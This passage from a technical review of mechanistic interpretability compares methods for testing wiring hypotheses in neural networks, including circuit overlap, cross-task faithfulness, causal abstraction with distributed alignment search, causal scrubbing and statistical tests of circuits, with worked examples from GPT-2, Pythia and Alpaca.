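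Overlap does not show whether one circuit can do the other's task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, measure this with cross-task faithfulness. They run the network on task Y but leave only the circuit for X intact. Every connection outside it carries activations from a corrupted prompt. The result is

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅)

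where *m* is the normal score on Y, *m*_∅ is the score on the corrupted prompt and *m*_C is the score with only the circuit for X intact. A value of 1 means that this circuit is enough for Y, and 0 means that it is no better than the fully corrupted run.

The next table shows both measures for the five wirings, assuming the search returns the smallest circuit with at least 85% of the score. The last row adds a partly shared wiring, in which X needs A and B, and Y needs A and a third module, C.

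| Wiring | Circuit for X | Circuit for Y | IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | A | A | 1 | 1 |
| Split | A | B | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant | A or B | A or B | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Additive | A and B | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Serial | A and B | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Partly shared | A and B | A and C | 0.33 | 0 |

Neither circuit overlap nor faithfulness on the other task can distinguish shared, additive and serial wirings. Under the redundant wiring, the search may keep A for X and B for Y, so the circuits don't overlap even though each can do both tasks. Under the partly shared wiring, the circuits overlap but neither can do the other's task, so a faithfulness of zero doesn't prove that the circuits are fully separate.

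A component that appears in both circuits may have a different function in each. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the component's inputs, its outputs and its effects on later components.

### One operation learned twice

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among individual weights. They trained a network, froze its weights and then learned a mask for each subtask, which keeps some weights and removes the rest. They trained each mask to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performed the subtask. Inverting a mask removes the weights it had kept.

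In one experiment, networks received four numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. One of the networks was an LSTM, which processes its input in steps and can apply the same weights at each one. In the version below, it received one pair at a time, so it could have used a single adder for both. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1%.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
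|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for *a* + *b* | 4% | 96% |
| Only those for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for *c* + *d* | 99% | 3% |

This clear double dissociation between two uses of the same operation shows that the network has two separate adders, so separate parts can compute the same thing. The experiment also counts against redundancy, because each adder was tied to its own inputs and outputs and did not take over when the other was missing.

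Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations. The overall intersection over union (IoU) of the weights was low partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which limits the IoU to 0.26.

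Image classifiers with ten classes shared some of their weights between classes. Removing the weights that only one class needed greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. The remaining weights apparently detected features that several classes share.

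Another experiment suggests why a network might separate two functions. According to *A tale of two lexica*, Dobs and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture in 2022, one to categorise faces and one to categorise objects. Each did worse than the other on the task it had not learned. Features that suit faces are therefore less useful for objects, and vice versa, so a network that learns both tasks may perform better if it keeps those features separate. But this experiment cannot test any of the five wirings, because they concern modules within one network and it compared two.

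### Attention heads with the same role in two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether two tasks share components in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and whether the shared components play the same role in both. The tasks were indirect object identification and Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Both tasks require the network to pick one of several earlier words and copy it.

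The two circuits contained 32 distinct important heads, of which 25 appeared in both, giving an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.78. In both tasks, some of the shared heads detected a repeated word and others, the mover heads, copied the answer. The circuits differed in how they chose the word to copy. In the name task, three "inhibition" heads steered the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a "negative mover" head lowered its score. In the colour task, three other heads supplied information about the object in the question.

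GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always named one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over both the right and wrong colours. Forcing these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

The intervention gave the network information about which colours were wrong, so the gain in accuracy is unsurprising. The mover heads' response is better evidence of a common role. They attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the account of the name task, and their average contribution to the output roughly tripled. These results support partial sharing, with common heads for detection and copying and mostly separate heads for choosing between words. They don't rule out redundancy, because Merullo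 and colleagues searched for important heads one at a time, which can miss backup heads.

Hanna and colleagues later found an average IoU of only 0.27 among the circuits for these two tasks and a third, in which the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model must name what is in one of them. They studied larger models and counted connections rather than heads, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

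### Grammar and other abilities

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning and world knowledge. Hanna and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models have a similar division. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five "formal" tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five "functional" tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

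| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for two formal tasks overlapped only slightly more than circuits for other pairs of tasks, which is little evidence of a separate language module. Cross-task faithfulness gives some support for a division, because all five formal tasks formed one cluster when the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them best.

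Even within that cluster, one task's circuit typically recovered only 11% of the performance on another, whereas the shared hypothesis predicts a value near 100%. Some overlap with almost no transfer is closest to the partly shared row. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. Hanna and colleagues describe this common "backbone" as the main source of overlap, but excluding it lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

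The study could not rule out redundancy, because its search scored each connection separately, and a circuit that recovers 85% of performance may be only one of several that can.

### Arithmetic in different formats

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used a similar method with tighter controls on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models. Two tasks can have similar circuits just because they use the same words or numerals. The researchers therefore varied the format and the required operation separately:

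- The model calculated 2 * 1 + 3, and also "two times one plus three".
- It spelled out the same expression in words without calculating it.
- It named the first part of an expression to calculate, and answered a comparable question about the structure of a sentence.

The circuits for calculating with numerals and with words were similar, but those for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were different. The arithmetic circuits also could not do the linguistic tasks, even the one about sentence structure. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are largely separate. Given the controls, vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the circuits would also fail to transfer under the partly shared wiring hypothesis, because each lacks one step that the other task needs.

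Other studies suggest that "similar" circuits for arithmetic may still have few components in common. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared the top 1% of units for sums in numerals with the top 1% for sums in words, across 13 models. The average IoU was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. For two sets of equal size, an IoU of 0.145 means that they share about a quarter of their units. The overlap is small but far above the IoU of about 0.005 expected for random sets of that size.

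Models with more overlap between numerals and English words also tended to do better on the English sums (*r* = 0.75). This correlation doesn't show that sharing causes better performance. Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English and 6.8% in Italian. As Hanna and colleagues point out, a model that cannot do a task may have no mechanism for it. Low overlap in Italian could therefore result from the models' failure at the task rather than cause it.

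The overlap also depends on how many units the researcher counts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons by importance for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems. As the researchers included more neurons, the overlap among the three sets rose and then fell. This suggests a small common core with more specific neurons around it, and researchers could miss that pattern if they used a single cutoff.

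Shared components are also harder to interpret when the tasks require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected the answers to prompts in ordinary language. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might combine evidence in both tasks, or might only help to produce the answer. A researcher could separate these explanations by adding a task that requires a yes-or-no answer but no weighing of evidence.

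### Instructions and examples

A language model can learn what to do from an instruction, such as "give the opposite of this word", or from a list of example pairs. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested whether these two abilities use different attention heads. Their method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjusts the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task while keeping the weights fixed.

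The algorithm fits the gates twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. A head that helps the task keeps a high gate in both fits, and a head that interferes keeps a low one. If a head's gate is high in the first fit and low in the second, the task does not need that head in that configuration.

The researchers compared two abilities by fitting one set of gates to preserve performance on one format and destroy it on the other. They used six word tasks, including forming plurals, in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

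| Gates fitted to | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 98% | 98% |
| Keep examples, remove instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Keep instructions, remove examples | 0% | 21% |

The first set of fitted gates separated the abilities almost completely, but the second did not, because it also removed most of the performance on instructions. Performance remained robust in four of the six tasks when the gates preserved examples and in three when they preserved instructions. The split hypothesis therefore fits some tasks well, while others seem to need heads that serve both formats.

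The gates also worked on a task that the algorithm had not seen, so they probably did not only exploit quirks of the other five tasks. But the algorithm searched specifically for gates that would produce a dissociation. The result shows that suppressing certain heads in the model separates the abilities. It does not show that each of these heads serves only one ability in normal use.

Nam and colleagues also found signs of redundancy by repeating the ordinary fit from ten random starting points. On syntax tasks, an average fit marked about a quarter of the heads as helpful. Only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads, depending on the model, were marked helpful in all ten fits, while 68% to 73% were marked helpful in at least one. If each fit had marked a random quarter of the heads, about 95% would have been marked at least once and almost none all ten times. The results therefore varied less than random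 selection would, but still differed substantially between fits. On mathematical problems, 18% to 38% of heads were marked helpful in all ten fits.

The redundant wiring predicts such variation, because the pressure towards 0 removes whichever substitute is not needed for the fit. The variation also complicates every comparison of circuits in this section. If two searches for the same task return different heads, low overlap between two tasks is weak evidence that they use separate mechanisms. A researcher should first measure the overlap between repeated searches for one task and use that as the baseline.

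### Roles that move during training

The heads that perform a role can also change as training continues. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training text. Pythia's developers published 154 saved versions (checkpoints) of each model.

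In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week also lost that function, just as a head in the last layer gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

The researchers then checked whether the algorithm for indirect object identification had changed. In this algorithm, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to direct attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. For each of these three steps, the researchers measured how much of the relevant effect came from heads with the expected role. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically when individual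 heads changed roles.

This measure is partly circular, because at each checkpoint the researchers selected heads that already showed the expected behaviour. It could still have detected a new algorithm, since the shares would have fallen if heads with other roles had taken over. Tigges and colleagues caution that the results may differ for more complex tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

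The distinction matches the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between an algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out, which *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends borrowing. "Head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" is a claim about the parts, and in this model it was true at 10 billion tokens and false at 50 billion. It was true at both points that some heads copy the name that the previous step has left available, which is a claim about the algorithm.

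A wiring hypothesis about specific heads therefore applies only to the checkpoint on which the researcher tested it. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 3 at one checkpoint and by 0 at another. The average effect of 1.5 is wrong for both. To compare checkpoints, the researcher can instead define the module by a behavioural test, such as "all heads that attend to a name and copy it", and find the heads that pass it at each checkpoint. A developer who monitors a particular head would also need to check that head again after further training.

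Tigges and colleagues did not establish how one head replaces another, though they suggest self-repair may play a part. Ablating the original head shortly before the change should make the later head take over at once if it was already a backup, but should cause a lasting drop in task performance if the later head learned the role only afterwards.

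## Comparing candidate algorithms by exchanging activations

Causal abstraction is a method for testing claims about a network's algorithm rather than about particular heads. The researcher writes each candidate algorithm as a small causal model and proposes which part of the network holds each variable. If the proposal is right, copying a part's activations from one run into another should change the network's answer as the causal model predicts.

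### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. One candidate algorithm computes *x* + *y* first and then adds *z*. The researcher proposes that the activations at some location *L* hold the intermediate sum, then tests this by running the network on (1, 2, 3) with the activations at *L* replaced by those from a run on (4, 5, 6). In the candidate algorithm, the same exchange changes the intermediate sum from 3 to 9, so if the proposal is right, the network's answer should change from 6 to 12. This exchange, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a prediction of the exact answer.

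Some pairs of inputs are more informative than others. An answer of 12 would favor the candidate over the idea that *L* plays no part, but not over its closest rivals, as the table shows for the same run on (1, 2, 3).

| What *L* holds | Answer after exchange with (4, 5, 6) | Answer after exchange with (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 13 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 16 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
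| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of exchanges after which the network and the small model give the same answer:

IIA = (number of exchanges with matching answers) / (number of exchanges)

A wrong candidate can still score above zero. If *L* holds *y* + *z*, the candidate *x* + *y* predicts the correct answer for 6.7% of random pairs of inputs. On a task with yes-or-no answers, a wrong candidate may be right half the time or more, so scores should be compared with a baseline.

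Redundant modules complicate the test. If two modules both hold *x* + *y*, exchanging activations with (4, 6, 9) at only one of them leaves the network with two conflicting sums, 3 and 10. The redundant wiring does not predict which sum the network will use. Exchanging activations at both modules removes the conflict, and the output should be 13.

A variable may also be spread over several neurons. For example, two neurons might have activations of 2 and 1 on one input and 7 and 3 on another, and the network might use only their sum. Copying just the first neuron's activation from the second input gives a sum of 8, which neither input produces. To change the sum from 3 to 10 while leaving the difference at 1, the researcher has to set the neurons to 5.5 and 4.5. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, exchanges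 some of those coordinates and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the small model's as often as possible.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general mathematical theory of the method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, so a perfect score does not single out one algorithm.

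### Four candidates for a price question

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used an extended version of DAS to compare four candidate algorithms in Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. This was an early case of choosing between causal hypotheses about a general-purpose language model. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two prices, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

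All four candidates solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not distinguish them, but exchanging activations between prompts can. Suppose Alpaca is asked whether $4 lies between $2 and $6 in one prompt, and whether $7 lies between $5 and $9 in another. The answer to both is yes. If Alpaca checks whether the amount is above the lower limit, exchanging the result of that check changes nothing, because it is "true" in both prompts. If Alpaca instead computes the midpoint of the range, the exchange changes the midpoint in the first prompt from $4 to $7. The $4 amount is then $3 from the midpoint, more than half the range's $4 width, so the answer should change to no.

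The next table shows the highest accuracy each candidate reached at any tested layer and position. The baseline is the approximate accuracy with a random rotation. The last column rescales each candidate's accuracy so that the baseline is 0% and Alpaca's accuracy on the task is 100%.

| Candidate | Variable exchanged | Baseline | Best IIA | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.50 | 0.90 | 114% |
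| Left and right boundary | The same, and is it below the upper limit? | 0.50 | 0.86 | 103% |
| Midpoint distance | Midpoint of the range | 0.60 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.60 | 0.72 | 48% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two limits separately. The two boundary candidates clearly did better than the others, and the difference is clearer after rescaling. "Left boundary" scored higher than "left and right boundary", but that doesn't make it the better account. The second candidate includes the first and makes an additional claim, so it has more ways to fail. Wu and colleagues treat the second as the better account of Alpaca.

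The low score for bracket identity also applies only to the places searched, which were the positions from the first digit of the amount onwards, in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. The prompt states the range earlier, so Alpaca could represent it there as a single variable and pass on only the information needed for the comparison.

DAS had a rotation with 16.8 million entries to adjust, so it might have found a match by chance. Wu and colleagues ran several checks:

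- At one of the best locations, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the accuracy of "left and right boundary" from 0.83 to 0.53.
- In an untrained network of the same design, DAS reached accuracies of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. These rotations scored zero on new prompts.
- In Alpaca, a rotation learned for the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51.
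- Rotations learned with "yes" and "no" still scored 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" and "False".

Transfer to new prompts is the most convincing of these, because a rotation that fit only quirks of the training prompts would probably fail on others.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Qwen 2.5 with half a billion. One track of this benchmark tests methods for locating causal variables, such as whether an addition requires carrying a 1. It fixes the algorithm and compares methods for finding its variables, unlike the Alpaca study, which chose between algorithms. DAS performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set, were no better than individual neurons. DAS has the advantage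 of training on the variable in question, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about that variable.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A score between the baseline and 100% could mean that the candidate is roughly right for every input, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) investigated this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested seven candidates at each of its 12 layers. There was one candidate for each number, one for each sum of two numbers and one for the complete sum.

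Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. In between, *x* + *y* fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and can use *x* but not *z* when it reaches *y*. No partial sum fitted perfectly, and the network did not switch cleanly from one stage to the next at any layer.

The complete sum scored 100% at every layer, including layers where the network had not yet added anything. A large enough set of directions contains all the information about the input that affects the answer, so exchanging activations along them always produces the other input's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this candidate trivial because it doesn't describe the steps between input and answer. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore select the least informative candidate.

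They therefore let different candidates apply to different inputs, and measure a combination's strength by the share of inputs it assigns to a non-trivial candidate. An algorithm finds the largest set of inputs on which one candidate reaches a required accuracy, removes those inputs and repeats. They also tested this on logic problems such as "not (true and not false)". When they required perfect accuracy, single candidates covered at most half of the 64 possible problems, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every candidate covered all the problems, so combining them made no difference.

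These gains are partly automatic. The search assigns inputs to candidates based on which exchanges succeed, and it starts with the largest set that any one candidate can cover, so adding candidates can hardly reduce the coverage. Because the search can choose a candidate separately for each input, a combination could fit accidental successes. A stricter test would use a rule fixed in advance, such as "the network adds *x* and *y* first when *x* is at most 3", and check it on inputs not used to choose it.

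### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes the value of a variable and checks whether the answer changes correctly. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a related test that keeps the variable's value the same and checks whether performance is preserved.

In the addition network, suppose that *L* holds *x* + *y*. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) have the same value of *x* + *y*, so copying the activations at *L* from the second run into the first should leave the answer at 6. If *L* held *y* + *z* instead, the answer would become 12. Where the hypothesis implies that a part of the network does not matter, the researcher replaces its activations with those from random inputs. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements together, working backwards from the output to the input. The score is the share of performance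 that remains, where 0% corresponds to the loss (prediction error) after shuffling the correct answers and 100% to the normal loss.

Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. One claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output, and two more described how those heads compute it. Testing the first claim with one of the other two preserved 88% or 84% of performance, depending on which was added, and testing all three together preserved 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail, as with "left and right boundary" in Alpaca.

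In a second experiment, a simple hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer model preserved only 35% of performance. Adding more routes for information to the hypothesis raised the score to 86%. Part of such a rise can come from replacing fewer activations rather than from a better understanding of the network.

A hypothesis can also score well while omitting components whose effects cancel. Suppose a main component adds 3 to the logit difference, a helper adds 1 and an opposing component subtracts 1, for a total of 3. If the hypothesis includes only the main component, the researcher can scramble the other two. If they then contribute zero on average, the total is still 3 and the hypothesis appears complete. Redwood Research describes a similar problem with components that inhibit a useful shortcut, and proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. Here, an adversary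 who added the opposing component would lower the total to 2, revealing that something else was missing.

In a later comment, one of the researchers wrote that the team had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the method's negative results. He thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model. Another researcher replied that an account of modular arithmetic in small networks had held up well under the test. Both views are compatible with the scores above, since a good explanation of a small network can pass the test even if most explanations of larger networks turn out to be incomplete.

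### Why a high score is not model evidence

Interchange intervention accuracy, like model evidence, increases with correct predictions, but it has no Occam penalty for a flexible mapping between the small model and the network. DAS reports the score of the best mapping it finds, whereas model evidence would average over all the mappings the hypothesis allowed before the experiment.

For example, an experimenter might make ten exchanges with yes-or-no answers. One candidate has a fixed mapping and predicts nine of the answers correctly. A rival allows 1,024 mappings, one for every possible sequence of ten answers, so its best mapping is 100% accurate, compared with 90% for the fixed mapping. If the rival's mappings are equally probable beforehand and each prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong, the results have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.039, under the fixed mapping and 1/1,024,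 or 0.001, under the rival. The evidence therefore favours the fixed mapping by about 40 to 1. New exchanges would probably favour it too, because a mapping chosen only to match the first ten answers is not especially likely to predict the eleventh.

Model evidence also requires every candidate to predict the same data. In the Alpaca study, DAS learned a separate rotation for each candidate, so the four scores come from different exchanges. A Bayesian comparison would need a single set of exchanges for which every candidate predicts every answer, as in the table for the addition network.

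*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complex, almost any algorithm that solves a task perfectly matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that each layer could produce any possible answer given the right activations, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.

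The proof uses the fact that if the activations at a layer identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can calculate the algorithm's variable from them, even if the network never does. After the exchange, the mapping can set the activations to values that produce the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. In one task, a network had to judge whether two equalities, *a* = *b* and *c* = *d*, were both true or both false. With a linear mapping like the rotation in DAS, accuracy for the separate equalities fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network used them. With a small neural network as the mapping, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer and so no longer indicated a location. The most complex mapping still reached over 80% accuracy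 in an untrained network.

They found the same pattern on indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. A complex mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match stayed nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a linear mapping rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

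The most direct response is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable if there is independent reason to believe the network encodes the variable linearly. But some variables are encoded non-linearly, and a linear search could miss them. Requiring linearity also doesn't remove the problem completely. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, a linear mapping scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping itself had learned part of the task. The score of 0.90 for "left boundary" in Alpaca was also above the task accuracy of 0.85, though Wu and colleagues suggest that an exchange sometimes puts the network in a better state.

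Another response is to test the mapping on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex mapping's accuracy was low. Similarly, the apparent matches in the Alpaca study's untrained network vanished on new prompts. Mueller and colleagues include new names in their benchmark's private test set. Such tests catch a mapping that has memorised its training examples, but one that has learned a general rule on its own could still pass. Running the same search on an untrained network partly guards against this.

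Researchers can also report the accuracy for mappings of increasing complexity. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity, and point out that earlier researchers faced the same question with probes. Bayesian model selection is one possible answer, since Immer and colleagues used model evidence to choose a probe's complexity. Applying it to activation exchanges would require a prior over which mappings are plausible.

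### When two interpretations are equivalent

Two candidate algorithms may differ in wording but describe the same process. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They developed a test that lets researchers check whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what it is.

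The test makes variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then measures how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into another's. If the two networks use different algorithms, each should resemble its own variants more than the other network. If they use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other network more about as often as it resembles its own variants more. The score, called congruity, is 1 when each outcome occurs half the time and 0 when a network always resembles its own variants more.

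Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They produced 100 variants of each, with different designs and weights. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

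On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found similar circuits within each family and different ones between them. If the congruity result is reliable, a researcher could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to the one with 2.8 billion.

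The comparison between families is less conclusive than the one between sorting and counting. GPT-2 and Pythia models differ in training data and design as well as in circuits, and any of these differences could make their activations less alike. A better test would compare two networks from the same family that solve the task in different ways. If congruity were still low, the difference in algorithm would be the more likely cause.

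## Statistical tests of circuits, and ties between them

One kind of wiring hypothesis is that a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections, produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when they replace all activations outside it. A faithfulness score means little without a standard of comparison, and it doesn't show whether a different circuit would score just as well.

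### Three tests of an ideal circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of the usual expectations for an ideal circuit, which are that it performs as well as the full network, that the network can't do the task without it, and that it contains no unnecessary connections. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

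The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full network prompt by prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the network's score, the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − ½| < *ε*.

With *ε* = 0.1, this means the circuit beats the network on 40% to 60% of prompts. The circuit passes if the data do not contradict this.

The independence test removes the circuit and compares the score of the remaining network with the score of the intact network. If the circuit alone produced the intact network's score, the two scores should be statistically independent across prompts. The test measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships. Shuffling one set of scores many times shows how large the HSIC would be by chance. A circuit passes if the data are consistent with independence.

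The minimality test examines one connection at a time. Removing connection *e* from circuit *C* changes the score *s* by an average of

*δ*(*e*, *C*) = E|*s*(*C*) − *s*(*C* without *e*)|.

To find out how small a change must be to count as negligible, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. A connection counts as unnecessary if the data show that its *δ* exceeds no more than 90% of these reference changes. The circuit fails the test if it has even one such connection, after a correction for the number of connections tested.

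Shi and colleagues tested six circuits, all in models far smaller than current ones. Two are in tiny transformers that a compiler built from written programs, so the true circuits were known exactly. A two-layer model contains the induction circuit, and a four-layer model contains the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's description. The other two circuits are in GPT-2 small. One performs indirect object identification, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

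| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Same scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object identification | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the main results list the circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the random ones. The failures of the two GPT-2 circuits are easier to interpret because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object identification circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

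The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the network and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the network on every prompt would therefore fail, while one that scored 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the other half would pass, although it reproduces the network's behaviour badly.

A circuit can also pass the equivalence or independence test because the experimenter collected too little data. If a circuit beats the network on 2 of 10 prompts, the p-value is 0.18, so the circuit passes the equivalence test. If it beats the network on 20 of 100 prompts, the same proportion, the p-value is far below 0.05 and it fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference. In the independence test, the HSIC rounds to 0.001 for the induction circuit, which passed, and for the docstring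 and indirect object identification circuits, which failed. A Bayes factor would help because it can distinguish data that support independence from data that are too few to refute it.

The three tests also assume that an ideal circuit exists. The next table shows the results they would give on a task that modules A and B perform together, if scores vary between prompts and the tests make no errors.

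| Wiring | Proposed circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Additive | A and B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Redundant | A | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Redundant | A and B | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Under the redundant wiring, no circuit passes all three tests. If the circuit includes only A, the network still performs the task through B when A is removed. If it includes both, each looks unnecessary because the minimality test removes one connection at a time. These failures may therefore indicate redundancy rather than a badly drawn circuit. Researchers could check by removing the seemingly unnecessary connections together.

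### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also used two less demanding tests of whether a circuit is better than chance. They built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the input to the output until each reached a chosen size. The sufficiency test checks whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits built this way. To pass at a significance level of 0.05, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

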